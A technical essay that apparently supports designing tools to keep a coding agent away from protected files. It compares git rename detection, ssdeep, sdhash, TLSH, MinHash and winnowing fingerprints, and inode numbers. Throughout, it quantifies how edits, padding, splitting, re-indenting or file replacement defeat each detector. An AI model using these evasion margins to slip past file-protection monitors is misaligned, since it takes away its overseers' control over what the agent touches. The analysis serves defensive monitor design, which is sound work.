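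With the `-B` option, git can split a rewritten file into a deletion and a creation. It does so if the deleted and inserted material together exceed 50 per cent of the size of the smaller version. Replacing all 4,000 bytes of `config/service.conf` with 4,000 unrelated bytes gives a sum of 8,000 bytes, above the limit of 2,000. The old content then becomes a rename source, and git can match it to the moved file.

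By the same rule, git also splits a 100-line file when someone has merely edited more than 25 of its lines, because each changed line counts as 40 deleted and 40 inserted bytes. If git matches neither half with another file, it rejoins them and reports a modification. It displays the change as a complete rewrite only if more than 80 per cent of the original is gone.

Break detection has practical problems. When Suchánek tried it, git found the moved file but labelled it a copy. Newren wrote that break detection and rename detection have "a bug or two" when used together, that git's merge code assumes break detection is off, and that supporting it would make merges orders of magnitude slower.

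Copy detection, the `-C` option, adds the old versions of modified files to the sources. This is enough for the refilled name, because git treats the path as a modified file and compares its old content with the moved file. For the sixth action, a plain copy, the original is unmodified, so the user must also add `--find-copies-harder`, which makes every unmodified file a source. In a project of 20,000 files, git may then have to score each new file against all 20,000. The default threshold remains 50 per cent, and a number after `-C` changes it.

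The table shows what each option adds, assuming that the agent leaves the moved or copied text unchanged.

| What the agent does | Default | `-B` | `-C` | `-C` with `--find-copies-harder` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the file, and an unrelated file takes its name | miss | match | match | match |
| Copies the file and leaves the original alone | miss | miss | miss | match |
| Copies the file and changes one line of the original | miss | miss | match | match |
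| Copies the file into an ignored directory | miss | miss | miss | miss |

Git has these gaps because it is designed to explain where new files came from, not because of how it scores similarity. A tool that protects one known file can compare it with every new or changed file on the disk, including files git ignores. That takes one comparison per file, so the tool doesn't need a list of likely sources.

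### The order of matching

Git first pairs files with identical content by looking up their hashes. It then compares files with the same base name, the last part of the path, such as `service.conf`. This step runs only if break and copy detection are both off. In an ordinary comparison, the name must occur exactly once among the remaining sources and once among the remaining destinations. In a merge, git can sometimes match a file with a common name, such as `Makefile`, based on where other files in its directory moved.

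The base-name step uses a stricter threshold, halfway between the normal one and 100 per cent (75 per cent by default). A pair that scores lower can still match in the last step, which scores every remaining source against every remaining destination at the normal threshold. For each new file, git keeps the four best candidates. It then sorts all the candidates by score, breaking ties in favour of pairs with the same base name, and accepts them from the top down.

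Without copy detection, each source can have only one new name. If the agent deletes `config/service.conf` and writes two lightly edited versions elsewhere, git reports one as a rename and the other as a new file. A rule that relied on this output would protect only the version reported as a rename.

The base-name step exists because most moved files keep their names. According to a comment in git's source code, over 76 per cent of renames in the Linux kernel changed only the directory, as of early 2020. The share was over 64 per cent in the compiler gcc, over 79 per cent in the browser engine Gecko and over 89 per cent in the browser engine WebKit. Comparing these files first avoids many other comparisons.

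The base-name step can make git miss a better match. Suppose the agent deletes the original and creates two files. `archive/service.conf` has 20 changed lines and scores 80 per cent, while `config/main.conf` has 5 changed lines and scores 95 per cent. Git accepts the first file in the base-name step and reports the second, closer version as new. With 30 changed lines, `archive/service.conf` would score only 70 per cent, and git would choose `config/main.conf` in the last step. According to a comment in the code, git's developers accept this trade-off for speed.

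### The limit on pairs

The last step becomes slow in large commits because the number of pairs is the number of sources times the number of destinations. Git skips the step if this product exceeds the square of a limit. The default limit is 1,000 for ordinary comparisons and 7,000 for merges, which allows 1 million and 49 million pairs. For example, if 2,000 new files are still unmatched, git runs the step in an ordinary comparison only if at most 500 deleted files are unmatched too. Files already matched by hash or base name don't count toward the product.

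Newren (2021, *rename*) raised the limits from 400 and 1,000 to their present values in July 2021. He argued that earlier timing tests had used files about five times too large and that processors had since become faster. In his own test, git took 2 seconds to match 1,300 renamed files and 60 seconds to match 7,100. He rejected a time limit because the result would depend on how busy the computer was.

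Above the limit, git matches a file with a new base name only if its content is identical, and a file that kept its base name only if its content is at least 75 per cent similar. Even in the most favourable case, `config/service.conf` can then have at most 25 changed lines instead of 50, so git does not recognise the version with 30 changed lines, whatever its name. An agent that reorganises thousands of files in one commit can exceed the limit without intending to hide any of them.

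Searching for copies reaches the limit much sooner. In the project with 20,000 files, `--find-copies-harder` exceeds 1 million pairs once 51 new files remain unmatched. Git then leaves out the unmodified sources if that brings the number of pairs back under the limit. Git still matches exact copies, because it looks up hashes before it checks the limit, but it misses edited copies of unmodified files.

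### Identical files and renamed directories

When several files are identical, git prefers a match with the same base name, but it can still match the wrong file because it doesn't compare the directories. Zarkadas (2021), in *Directory rename detection breaks if repo has a lot of similar/identical files*, showed this in a test repository where the directories `a` and `z` held some identical files. After one branch moved both directories into `new/`, git matched `a/base/base.txt` with `new/z/base/base.txt`, and `z/base/base.txt` with `new/a/base/base.txt`.

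This mistake makes no difference to a rule that protects a text. It matters if the user wants to protect a live service's settings but let the agent edit an identical test copy. After the move, the protection may pass to the test copy, leaving the agent able to edit the live settings.

Zarkadas noticed the problem because git used the wrong pairs in a later step. During a merge, git uses the renames of single files to detect whether a directory has moved. If `x/a`, `x/b` and `x/c` are now in `z`, git can place a file that the other branch added as `x/d` at `z/d`. If the files went to several directories, git chooses the one that received the most. In Zarkadas's example, git treated `z` as renamed to `new/a` and stopped with a false conflict. He proposed choosing the pair of paths with the longest common ending.

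A plain path rule for `x/d` also stops matching its file when a merge infers a directory rename and moves the file, even though nobody renamed that file. A merge infers a directory rename only if the old directory has disappeared on at least one side, and `git diff` doesn't infer them at all.

### Moving and editing in separate commits

Developers often advise each other to rename a file in one commit and edit it in the next, but this helps only in certain cases (Sixt, 2026). The advice came up on git's mailing list in May 2026, in a discussion of *git rename/moved status unreliable in ruby* (Stettler, 2026). Stettler had moved Ruby classes into a new namespace, which wraps the class in an extra block and indents almost every line, so git reported a deleted file and a new one. One reply recommended separate commits. Sixt called this a fallacy, and Hamano (2026) called the advice misleading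 unless its limits are stated.

Whether git detects a rename depends on which snapshots it compares. `git log` goes through the history commit by commit. If the agent renames `config/service.conf` in one commit and changes 60 lines in the next, the first comparison finds an exact rename and the second finds an edited file at an unchanged path. A `git diff` between the first and last snapshots misses the rename because their versions of the file have a similarity score of only 40 per cent. `git merge` also compares end points rather than individual commits.

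| Sequence of commits | Commit by commit | End points only |
|---|---|---|
| Rename and change 60 lines in one commit | miss | miss |
| Rename, then change 60 lines | match | miss |
| Rename, then re-indent every line | match | miss |
| Delete the file, then add it unchanged under a new name | miss | match |

In the last row, by contrast, a commit-by-commit comparison can't pair the deletion with the addition because no single commit contains both, but a comparison of the end points finds identical content. To catch both cases, a tool has to make both comparisons or keep a record of the protected file's content after the file disappears.

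Comparing in steps also requires the intermediate versions. An agent may rename and rewrite a file several times before anyone commits, leaving git with only the versions from before and after the work. A hook that compares the project before and after each tool call would shorten the steps, which would also help track files that change gradually over many edits. It would still miss a file that is renamed and rewritten within a single shell command.

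Stettler also asked whether git could ignore white space when it scores files. Jeff King, another git developer, replied that he didn't think anybody had looked into it, and sketched a two-line change that skips spaces and tabs in text files. The change would need an option to switch it on, and git's earlier check on file size could still reject a pair if one version had far more white space. The skipped characters would still count towards the file's size, as carriage returns do now. If they made up a quarter of the larger file, a re-indented version would score 75 per cent instead of 0.

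Chris Torek thought it safer to shorten runs of white space than to remove them all. Hamano suggested choosing the method by file type. He noted that a better method would also work on existing history, because git stores snapshots and not renames.

### What studies of accuracy have measured

Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of real matches that the tool finds. Three studies report figures for git or similar methods, all from ordinary software development in which nobody was trying to avoid detection. These figures therefore indicate how often a tool loses a file by accident. The evasion margin is the better guide when someone deliberately edits a file until it no longer matches.

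In *Incremental Origin Analysis of Source Code Files*, Steidl, Hummel and Juergens (2014) looked for unrecorded file moves in seven Java projects kept in Subversion. Subversion records a move explicitly only if the developer uses its own command. They reported that up to 38.9 per cent of current files had an incomplete history, although a file with two missing moves counts twice. The highest figure came from ArgoUML, which had lost its older records when it switched to Subversion from another system. The lowest figure was 3.3 per cent.

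Their method also matches files by shared content, but with two thresholds instead of one. It cuts the code into runs of 25 tokens. An old file counts as the origin of a new one if at least 70 per cent of the new file's runs occur in the old file and at least 60 per cent of the old file's runs occur in the new one. For files that keep their name, a separate test uses runs of 5 tokens and lowers both thresholds to 50 per cent.

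When the name test ran first, the method found 98 to 99 per cent of the recorded moves in three projects and 86 per cent in a fourth, Autofocus 3. It found fewer there because the developers had deleted some files and later restored them, and the method compares each version only with the one before.

To estimate precision, nine developers from two projects judged samples, mainly of unrecorded moves. They accepted 95 per cent of the matches in ConQAT, the researchers' own product, and 90 per cent in Autofocus. Some of the rejected matches were files that every component must have, with the same name and nearly the same text. These results don't apply to git, which uses a different score and threshold. Steidl and colleagues knew of no scientific evaluation of git's method at the time.

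Higo, Hayashi and Kusumoto (2020), in *On Tracking Java Methods with Git Mechanisms*, tested git's matching on files that each held a single Java method, a named block of code. They picked one method at random from each of 182 projects and identified by hand 426 renames or copies of these methods. They then ran git at 13 similarity thresholds from 20 to 80 per cent, once with the methods' original lines and once with FinerGit, their own tool, which puts each token on a separate line.

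| Format of the file | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lines | 20% | 93.0% | 57.0% |
| One token per line | 55% | 95.7% | 68.8% |

With the original lines, git seldom reported a false match but missed many real ones, even at a threshold far below its default. It missed them because the files are small. In a three-line method, renaming one variable and the method itself can change two of the three lines. With one token per line, the same renames leave 8 of 10 lines unchanged. FinerGit best balanced false matches against missed ones at a threshold of 50 per cent, and below that its precision fell quickly.

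Both recall figures are probably too high. Higo and colleagues identified the true renames by running FinerGit at a threshold of 20 per cent and then checking its results, so they could easily have missed renames that scored lower. Git's recall may well be higher for whole source files, which are usually much longer than one method, but the study didn't measure it. Its results are most relevant to short protected files, such as one with a few access keys.

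*HistoryFinder* (Islam et al., 2025) tested whether tools can list all the commits that changed a given method, using 400 methods from 40 Java projects. The correct answers came from the combined results of five tools. Two people checked every commit and added missing ones, which took each of them about 300 hours. Two of the tools were forms of `git log -L`, which follows part of a file through its history by line numbers or by function name.

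On the 200 methods from newly chosen projects, the line-number form had 49 per cent precision and 77 per cent recall, and the function-name form had 41 and 69 per cent. HistoryFinder, the researchers' own program, reached 96 and 98 per cent. It looks first for a method with the same signature (its name and parameters), then for one with a similar body in the same file, and finally in other files changed by the same commit.

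These percentages count commits, not renames, so they don't measure the error rate of `git diff`. One missed move can make a tool miss all of a method's earlier commits, and one wrong match can add the history of another method. A protection rule that follows a file from version to version has the same problem, because after one missed match it no longer has the right file to compare with the next version.

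People also disagree about which file or method continues an earlier one. Islam and colleagues rechecked the reference histories of 200 methods from an earlier study and changed 40 histories, adding 59 commits and removing 186, not counting changes to formatting, comments or annotations.

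## Similarity digests and text fingerprints

Git needs the content of both files to score their similarity. A monitor watching an agent may have only the new file, and keeping a copy of a confidential original creates a second file to protect. The monitor can store a summary of the original instead. A similarity digest, or fuzzy hash, is a short summary of a whole file, built so that similar files get similar digests. A text fingerprint is a set of hashes of short passages, which a tool can use to find text that two files share.

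Forensic investigators use digests to find edited versions of known files on a disk, and malware analysts use them to group related programs. Three common digests are ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH. Each records different features of a file, so each fails on different kinds of edits.

### ssdeep

Kornblum (2006) avoided the shifting problem of fixed-length blocks by letting the content determine where each piece ends, so that an insertion changes only the pieces near it. Jakobs, Lambertz and Hilgert (2022), in *ssdeeper*, describe how his program ssdeep does this:

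1. A window of 7 bytes moves through the file one byte at a time, and ssdeep hashes the window's content at each position.
2. If dividing this hash by a number *b*, the block size, leaves a remainder of *b* − 1, the current piece ends there. This happens about once every *b* bytes.
3. ssdeep hashes each piece, keeps only 6 bits of the result and writes them as one of 64 characters.
4. It joins the characters into a string, then makes a second string in the same way with a block size of 2*b*. The digest consists of the block size and the two strings.

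The possible block sizes start at 3 and double each time. The program uses the largest one that gives at least 32 characters in the first string. For `config/service.conf`, this is probably 96, which gives about 42 characters in the first string and 21 in the second.

Two digests can be compared only if they share a block size, which usually rules out files whose lengths differ by more than a factor of four. The program also requires the two strings to share a run of seven characters. If they do, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, with a substitution counting double, and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means greater similarity.

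The score measures how similar the digests are, not the percentage of bytes the files share. In the ssdeep Project's *Getting Started with ssdeep*, a text file of 4,274 bytes scores 99 against a copy with one short line added, and the first 29 per cent of a large video file scores 43 against the whole file. According to the guide, a match does not prove that two files are related, and users should examine each matching pair.

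ssdeep works poorly on small files. In SourceForge's *Small Identical text files fail to match with the -d* (2012), a user compared two identical files of a few lines each and got a score of only 46. Kornblum replied that the method needs about 4 KB of input. Because short digests often match by accident, ssdeep caps the score at block sizes below 48. The cap is the length of the shorter digest string times a third of the block size. These files had a block size of 3 and a string of 46 characters, so their maximum score was 46. At 4,000 bytes, `config/service.conf` is about as small as a file can be for ssdeep to work well.

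The required run of seven characters makes accidental matches very rare. If two files have no pieces in common, the chance that two 42-character strings share such a run is about 3 in 10 billion. A false match therefore usually means that the files share a passage, such as a licence notice. In the running example, seven pieces cover about 670 bytes, or 17 lines.

The same requirement makes matches easy to miss. Jakobs and colleagues point out that the score falls to 0 if every seventh piece changes. In `config/service.conf`, changing about six bytes can do this. If 30 adjacent lines change, the other 70 still produce about 29 unchanged characters, and the file matches. If the 30 changed lines are spread evenly, no seven pieces in a row are unchanged, and the score is 0. Re-indenting every line also reduces the score to 0.

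ssdeep has this requirement because it speeds up searches through large databases of digests. A tool that protects a handful of files has little need for the extra speed, and Jakobs and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement where security matters more.

### sdhash

sdhash looks for unusual sequences instead of cutting the whole file into pieces. As Oliver, Forman and Cheng (2014), in *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests*, summarise the method, it finds 64-byte sequences that are statistically improbable, hashes them, and adds them to a series of Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the program uses the sequence's hash to choose a few positions and sets the bits there to 1. Two filters with many sequences in common also have many of the same bits set, so sdhash can compare the filters without the sequences themselves.

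Each filter covers about 10 kilobytes of the file, according to *Bytewise approximate matching* (Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues, 2025), so `config/service.conf` needs only one. To compare two files, sdhash checks every filter of one against every filter of the other and gives a score from 0 to 100. This works much like a search for a fragment, and a score of 100 typically means that the files are identical or that one contains the other. Adding text to a protected file therefore affects its sdhash score less than its git or ssdeep score.

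A single changed byte alters every 64-byte sequence that includes it. If the agent changes one character in each of 30 evenly spread lines, always in the same column, about half of the possible sequences in `config/service.conf` stay intact. With 60 lines, about a sixth stay intact. Re-indenting makes a change every 40 bytes, so no sequence stays intact. In a file this size, 62 evenly spaced changes are enough to alter every sequence, and fewer may be enough to defeat the match because the digest includes only unusual sequences.

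sdhash compares files by 64-byte sequences, and a file shorter than 64 bytes contains none. It therefore can't recognise a file that holds only a 40-byte access key, even if nobody has changed it.

### TLSH

TLSH counts very short combinations of bytes and ignores where they occur. Fuchs, Nagy and Buttyán (2023), in *A Practical Attack on the TLSH Similarity Digest Scheme*, give the steps for its default settings:

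1. A window of five bytes moves through the file one byte at a time. At each position, TLSH takes the six possible triplets that consist of the newest byte and two of the other four.
2. It hashes each triplet to a number from 0 to 255 and counts how often each number occurs. It keeps the counts for the numbers from 0 to 127.
3. It ranks the 128 counts and records in two bits whether each belongs to the lowest, second, third or highest quarter.
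4. It adds three bytes with a checksum, the file's length on a logarithmic scale, and two ratios that describe how the counts are distributed.

The digest is always 35 bytes long. TLSH can't produce one for some very repetitive files, because most of the counts would be zero.

Comparing two digests gives a distance, so a low number means the files are similar. A count that moves one or two quarters adds 1 or 2 points, and one that moves from the lowest quarter to the highest adds 6. Differences in length and in the ratios add more. Identical files have a distance of 0, and there is no fixed maximum. Oliver and colleagues recommend a threshold of 100 but say users should adjust it to their own files.

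Small, scattered edits have little effect. `config/service.conf` has 23,976 triplets, and each byte belongs to 18 of them. Changing one character in each of 30 lines alters 540 triplets, or about 2 per cent, and doing so in 60 lines alters between 4 and 5 per cent. Reversing the order of the lines affects only the triplets that cross a line end, at most about 8 per cent. These edits probably leave the distance well below 100, but the exact figure depends on how many counts were close to a quartile boundary.

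The disadvantage is that unrelated files can look similar. In the 2025 evaluation, Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues calculated what happens if every count is equally likely to be in any quarter. The expected difference per count is

0 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/8 + 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/8 = 1.625,

which gives a distance of 208 for 128 counts. To compare TLSH with the other digests, they subtracted the distance from 300 and divided by 3. On that scale, two completely unrelated files of similar length score about 31 out of 100, and by chance even 50 is possible. The recommended distance of 100 corresponds to a score of 67.

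Two configuration files in the same format are likely to have a smaller TLSH distance than two random files, because they use the same letters, punctuation and setting names. Anyone using TLSH would need to measure distances between the project's own unrelated files before choosing a threshold.

### How the digests perform in tests

Oliver and colleagues tested how many changes it took before each digest stopped matching. They used a program to edit 500 text and HTML files step by step. At each step, the program tried random changes, such as swapping two lines, deleting a word or replacing ten occurrences of a character, and kept the one that made the file look most different. It stopped when the digest no longer matched, or after 500 steps. The table shows the share of files for which the program broke the match, with the average number of steps in parentheses.

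| File size in bytes | ssdeep | sdhash | TLSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 100% (6.9) | 100% (14.5) | 20.6% (83.7) |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 100% (7.1) | 100% (26.3) | 12.7% (84.5) |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | 100% (7.9) | 97.2% (44.9) | 2.8% (78.7) |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 100% (10.3) | 32.9% (68.0) | 0% |
| Over 80,000 | 96.9% (1.4) | 0% | 0% |

The roughly 7 steps for ssdeep are close to the estimate of six changed bytes for `config/service.conf`, although one step could change more than one byte. The 1.4 steps in the last row don't fit the trend and may be a misprint. Oliver and colleagues also found that changing only the white space in C and C++ source files defeated both ssdeep and sdhash in every project they tried.

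The text experiment's results warrant caution because Oliver and Cheng helped design TLSH, and all three researchers worked at Trend Micro, the security company that publishes it. The experiment also counted missed matches but not false ones, so a digest that matched almost everything would have done very well. In a separate test on spam images, TLSH wrongly matched 29 of 414,505 unrelated pairs at the threshold of 100, while ssdeep and sdhash wrongly matched none.

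The program also used the score to choose its edits, so the results describe deliberate editing. Seven changes made by a colleague in ordinary work will usually weaken an ssdeep match less. TLSH is also vulnerable to someone who knows how it works. Fuchs and colleagues showed that deliberate changes to a program can defeat TLSH while preserving the program's function and most of its content.

In a 2025 evaluation, Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues tested ssdeep, sdhash, TLSH and a fourth digest, MRSHv2, on executable files, which contain machine code instead of text. They had no stake in any of the digests. The files included more than 6,000 Windows malware samples, thousands of versions of Firefox and Thunderbird, and the standard programs of several operating systems. They called the overall performance unsatisfactory and advised using the digests only as an aid.

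In a test of matching malware samples from the same family, ssdeep missed most pairs. TLSH found many more, but its matches were reliable only at scores above 80 (a distance below 60). In a test of matching programs with the same name from different operating system releases, TLSH did best, and ssdeep gave most pairs a score of 0.

The researchers also found a defect in sdhash that overfilled its filters and inflated its scores, giving some unrelated files a score of 100. The defect affected more than half of over 20,000 inputs, seriously in about 3.5 per cent of cases. Earlier studies may have reported wrong results because of it. The defect is rarer in small files, so it would probably not affect `config/service.conf`.

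These percentages don't apply to text. Recompiling a program after a small edit can change addresses throughout the file, whereas editing one line of a text leaves the other lines unchanged. Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti (2018), in *Beyond Precision and Recall*, found that changing a single machine instruction could reduce the similarity of two programs to zero.

The reasons for these results carry over to text, at least in part. When Windows loads an older 32-bit program, it may adjust many addresses in it, which scatters small changes across the file much as editing 30 separate lines does. Only TLSH handled this well. Other programs had a large block of data on disk that was missing in memory. For these, ssdeep and TLSH gave low scores, while sdhash still detected that the smaller version was part of the larger one. Shared icons and standard libraries caused false matches between harmless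 programs and malware, as licence notices do between text files.

### Resemblance and containment

A digest reduces the whole file to one summary. Fingerprints keep hashes of individual passages, so a tool can also measure how much of a protected file appears inside a larger one. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defined two measures for this. Let *S*(*A*) be the set of all passages of a fixed length in file *A*, including overlapping ones, and *S*(*B*) the same for file *B*. Then

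resemblance = |*S*(*A*) ∩ *S*(*B*)| / |*S*(*A*) ∪ *S*(*B*)|

containment of *A* in *B* = |*S*(*A*) ∩ *S*(*B*)| / |*S*(*A*)|.

The resemblance of two files, *A* and *B*, is the number of distinct passages they share divided by the number of distinct passages in the two files together. The containment of *A* in *B* is the share of *A*'s passages that also occur in *B*. If *A* is the protected file, containment measures how much of it a reader of *B* would see.

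The length of the passages affects both measures. Broder compared "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose" and found a resemblance of 60 per cent for single words, 50 per cent for pairs and 43 per cent for runs of three. Longer passages are more sensitive to small edits, because each changed word alters every passage that includes it, but they also preserve more information about word order.

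The next table shows both measures for `config/service.conf`, which has 3,976 passages of 25 characters. The values hold if no passage occurs twice, the changed characters are all in the same column, and any added text is unrelated.

| What the agent does | Resemblance | Containment of the protected file |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one character in each of 30 lines | 68% | 81% |
| Changes one character in each of 60 lines | 45% | 62% |
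| Reverses the order of the lines | about 27% | about 43% |
| Adds 4,000 characters | 50% | 100% |
| Adds 36,000 characters | 10% | 100% |
| Splits the file into three similar parts | 33 or 34% for each part | 33 or 34% for each part |

An agent can lower the resemblance as far as it likes by adding padding, but the containment stays at 100 per cent. Resemblance therefore has the same weakness as git's score, so a rule against reading should use containment instead.

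Containment also helps when the agent splits the file, provided the tool records which protected passages have appeared in any of the agent's new files. Each of the three parts contains only about a third of the passages, but together they contain 99 per cent.

### MinHash

Storing every passage's hash takes more space than the file itself, so tools keep a sample. Broder's method for estimating resemblance, now known as MinHash, gives every possible passage a random rank and keeps the passages with the lowest ranks, for example the lowest 100. In practice, the passage's hash serves as its rank.

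The method works because every passage in the two files has the same chance of being the lowest-ranked one. The probability that the lowest-ranked passage occurs in both files is therefore the number of shared passages divided by the total number of passages, which is the resemblance. A tool takes the 100 lowest ranks from the two samples together and counts how many belong to both files. If 68 do, the estimated resemblance is 68 per cent. Broder considered 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough. Storing them takes 300 to 800 bytes per document.

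A sample of fixed size can't estimate containment reliably. Suppose `config/service.conf` is part of a file of 400,000 characters. Only about one of the 100 lowest-ranked passages in the large file would come from the protected text, and there might be none. Broder instead kept every hash divisible by a chosen number, so that the sample grows with the file.

He tested MinHash on more than 30 million web pages and grouped those with a resemblance of at least 50 per cent. About 12.3 million pages resembled at least one other page that closely, and 5.3 million of them were in groups of identical pages. Near-copies and exact copies are therefore both common in ordinary collections.

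### Winnowing and its guarantee

Keeping only hashes that are divisible by some number leaves gaps of unpredictable length. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, collected fingerprints from 500,000 web pages in this way, keeping about one hash in 50, and found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters without a single fingerprint. Someone could have copied that whole stretch without causing a match. Their own method, winnowing, limits the gaps:

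1. Remove differences that don't matter, such as white space and capital letters.
2. Hash every passage of *k* characters, including overlapping ones.
3. Move a window over the resulting list, so that it always covers *w* consecutive hashes.
4. In each window, keep the smallest hash, or the rightmost one if several are equally small. If the previous window already selected the same hash at the same position, don't store it again.

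In the paper's example, the list of hashes begins 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, and each window covers four hashes. The first three windows all select the same 17. The fourth contains another 17 further to the right and selects that one. The complete list has 17 hashes in 14 windows, and winnowing keeps five of them.

Any run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters that occurs in both files produces at least one shared fingerprint. A run of that length contains exactly *w* passages, enough to fill one window. Since the choice depends only on the hashes in the window, winnowing selects the same hash in both files, wherever the run occurs. Shared runs shorter than *k* characters can match only through a hash collision.

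If the hashes are random, winnowing keeps a share of 2/(*w* + 1) of them. This is the probability that the second of two neighbouring windows adds a new fingerprint, because the two windows together cover *w* + 1 hashes and the second adds one only if the smallest of these is at either end. On the web pages, with *w* = 100, the predicted share was 1.980 per cent and the measured share 1.986 per cent. Schleimer and colleagues also proved that any method that chooses from each window by its content alone must keep at least 1.5/(*w* + 1) of the hashes, so winnowing is not far from the optimum.

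For `config/service.conf`, a tool could use *k* = 25 and *w* = 26, which guarantees finding every shared run of 50 characters. It would store about 295 fingerprints, which at 8 bytes each take up 2,360 bytes. That is more than half the size of the file and far more than the 35 bytes of a TLSH digest. A larger window saves space, but shared runs must then be longer for the tool to be guaranteed to find them.

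The guarantee sets a lower limit on the evasion margin. If the tool keeps all 4,000 characters, the file consists of 80 separate runs of 50, and winnowing finds a match as long as one of them is intact. An editor must therefore change at least 80 characters, spread through the whole file, to avoid a match. The versions with 30 and 60 changed lines are both certain to match. By comparison, 26 changed bytes can defeat git's default threshold, and about six can defeat ssdeep.

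A single search-and-replace can make more than 80 changes. Turning every equals sign into a colon, for example, can change all 100 lines. The longest unchanged runs then have 39 characters, so the guarantee no longer applies, although winnowing will probably still find some of the 25-character passages. Reversing the order of the lines has a similar effect, since each line is shorter than 50 characters. Re-indenting doesn't affect matching if the tool removes white space first, but removing white space also shortens the text and lowers the limit of 80 changes.

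One shared fingerprint is weak evidence that a file comes from the protected one. In a sample of 20,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found that 82 per cent of fingerprints occurred only once, but one passage occurred 3,270 times. The most common passages came from menus, legal notices and repetitive strings. A tool can fingerprint such standard text separately and ignore it, or require a minimum containment. If half of the 25-character passages must match, an editor again has to change 80 characters to avoid a match, because each change removes at most 25 of the 3,976 passages.

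Aiken's plagiarism detector MOSS, which has compared students' programs since 1997, uses winnowing and ignores code that the teacher supplied. Schleimer and colleagues wrote that users had never reported a false match caused by a hash collision, and that every missed match the team had seen was due to a programming error or a user's misunderstanding. This is the developers' account, not a measured error rate. Schleimer's team also observed that, for each type of document, most matches were real copies at a certain value of *k*, but a slightly smaller value produced many obvious false matches.

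Fingerprints can leak parts of the text, even though they don't reveal it directly. Someone who knows all of a 25-character passage except a four-digit code can hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for a match. A tool can prevent this by including a secret value in every hash, as long as the agent can't read that value.

### Fingerprints in data-loss prevention

Companies already use fingerprints in data-loss prevention software, which checks emails and shared files for confidential content and can block them. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* describes how this works in Purview, the company's data-protection software. An administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent template, and Purview stores a hash of its word pattern without keeping the form. A policy can then block emails that contain a completed copy. The feature also works in Teams, on the file services SharePoint and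 OneDrive, and on users' devices.

For partial matches, the administrator sets a percentage between 30 and 90 for each of three confidence levels. Microsoft's example uses 40 for low, 60 for medium and 80 for high. Low confidence misses the fewest documents but causes the most false matches, and high confidence does the reverse. The administrator can also require exactly the same text, in which case even a small deviation prevents a match. Microsoft warns in its deployment guidance that upgrading a document to a newer file format can prevent a 100 per cent match.

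The documentation doesn't make clear what the percentage measures. It describes the percentage as how much of the text in the file must match the fingerprint. Taken literally, this means a long answer in a form would lower the result, just as padding lowers resemblance. But the feature is meant for forms that people fill in, which needs a measure of containment. The documentation also says that Purview doesn't detect documents that lack some of the original form's text, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 30 per cent. An administrator would have to test shortened and padded copies to find out what the percentage measures.

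The template must have between 256 and 204,800 characters. `config/service.conf` would qualify, but a file with a single access key would not. Purview doesn't detect content in files larger than 4 MB, password-protected files, or files that contain only images. An organisation can store about 100 fingerprints, enough for its standard forms but not for every confidential file in a large project.

Purview's email policies check a document when someone tries to send it. By then, an agent may already have read the text and used it elsewhere. To stop the agent from reading an edited copy, a tool would have to compute the fingerprints before passing the file's content to the model.

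## Inode numbers, file IDs and labels attached to the file

Fingerprints and digests depend on a file's text, so they always stop matching after enough editing. An object ID, such as the inode number, is attached to the file itself, so editing doesn't change it as long as the system keeps the same file. But a copy gets a different ID, and so does the new file that many programs write in place of the old one whenever they save.

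To use the inode number as a key, a tool looks it up once and stores it with an identifier for the file system. When the agent asks for a path, the tool looks up the inode number of the file at that path and compares it with the stored number. It doesn't have to read the file, however large it is.

### Which operations change the inode

A file keeps its inode number when someone renames it within one file system or edits it in place. An agent therefore can't evade a rule that matches on inode number by editing the file in place, however many bytes it changes. The rule would still match `config/service.conf` after an agent overwrote all 4,000 of its bytes.

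A file moved to another file system gets a new inode, as a copy does. The rename operation works only within one file system, so between file systems `mv` copies the file and deletes the original. The command is the same either way, and the user may not know that a move crosses file systems, for example when an agent works in a container with the project on one disk and `/tmp` on another.

The most common cause of a new inode is saving by replacement, or safe-save. The program renames a finished temporary file over the old one, so the name points to a complete version even after a crash. Writing in place is riskier because the program usually empties the file first. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that a script run by the agent had emptied about 54 source files by opening each one for writing before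 reading it. The user asked for the tool to write temporary files and replace the originals with them, which would have kept the text but changed the inodes.

Shell commands also differ in whether they keep a file's inode. Redirecting output into an existing file keeps its inode, as does copying another file over it with `cp`. GNU `sed -i`, which edits a file from the command line, replaces the file with a new one. When a user switches branches, Git also replaces any file that differs between the two. After switching there and back, `config/service.conf` can have its original text but a new inode.

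### How editors and coding agents save

The text editor Vim can save a file by overwriting it or by replacing it with a new one. *nvim file backup* (jdhao, 2019) explains the `backupcopy` option in Neovim, an editor derived from Vim. With `yes`, the editor copies the original to a backup and overwrites the original. With `no`, it renames the original as the backup and writes a new file under the old name. With `auto`, it chooses between the two.

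Under `auto`, Vim's choice between writing a file in place and replacing it can depend on details unrelated to the text. In *why didn t inode change anymore with a hard link* (2020), a user noticed that Vim stopped changing a file's inode once the file had a second hard link. The umask, a setting that removes permissions from newly created files, could also affect the choice. Vim creates a trial file to check whether it can give a replacement the old file's permissions. Brabandt (2026) reported in *Commit* that a restrictive umask made this check fail, so Vim wrote in place and kept the inode. The same editor with the same options could therefore keep the inode on one computer and change it on another, until a patch corrected this in August 2026.

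By default, Emacs backs up a file by renaming the original, so the saved file gets a new inode, according to GNU Emacs' *Backup by Renaming or by Copying?*. It normally makes a backup only at the first save of an editing session, so later saves keep that inode. On macOS, a great many apps give a document a new inode at every save, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How apps save changed files* (2020).

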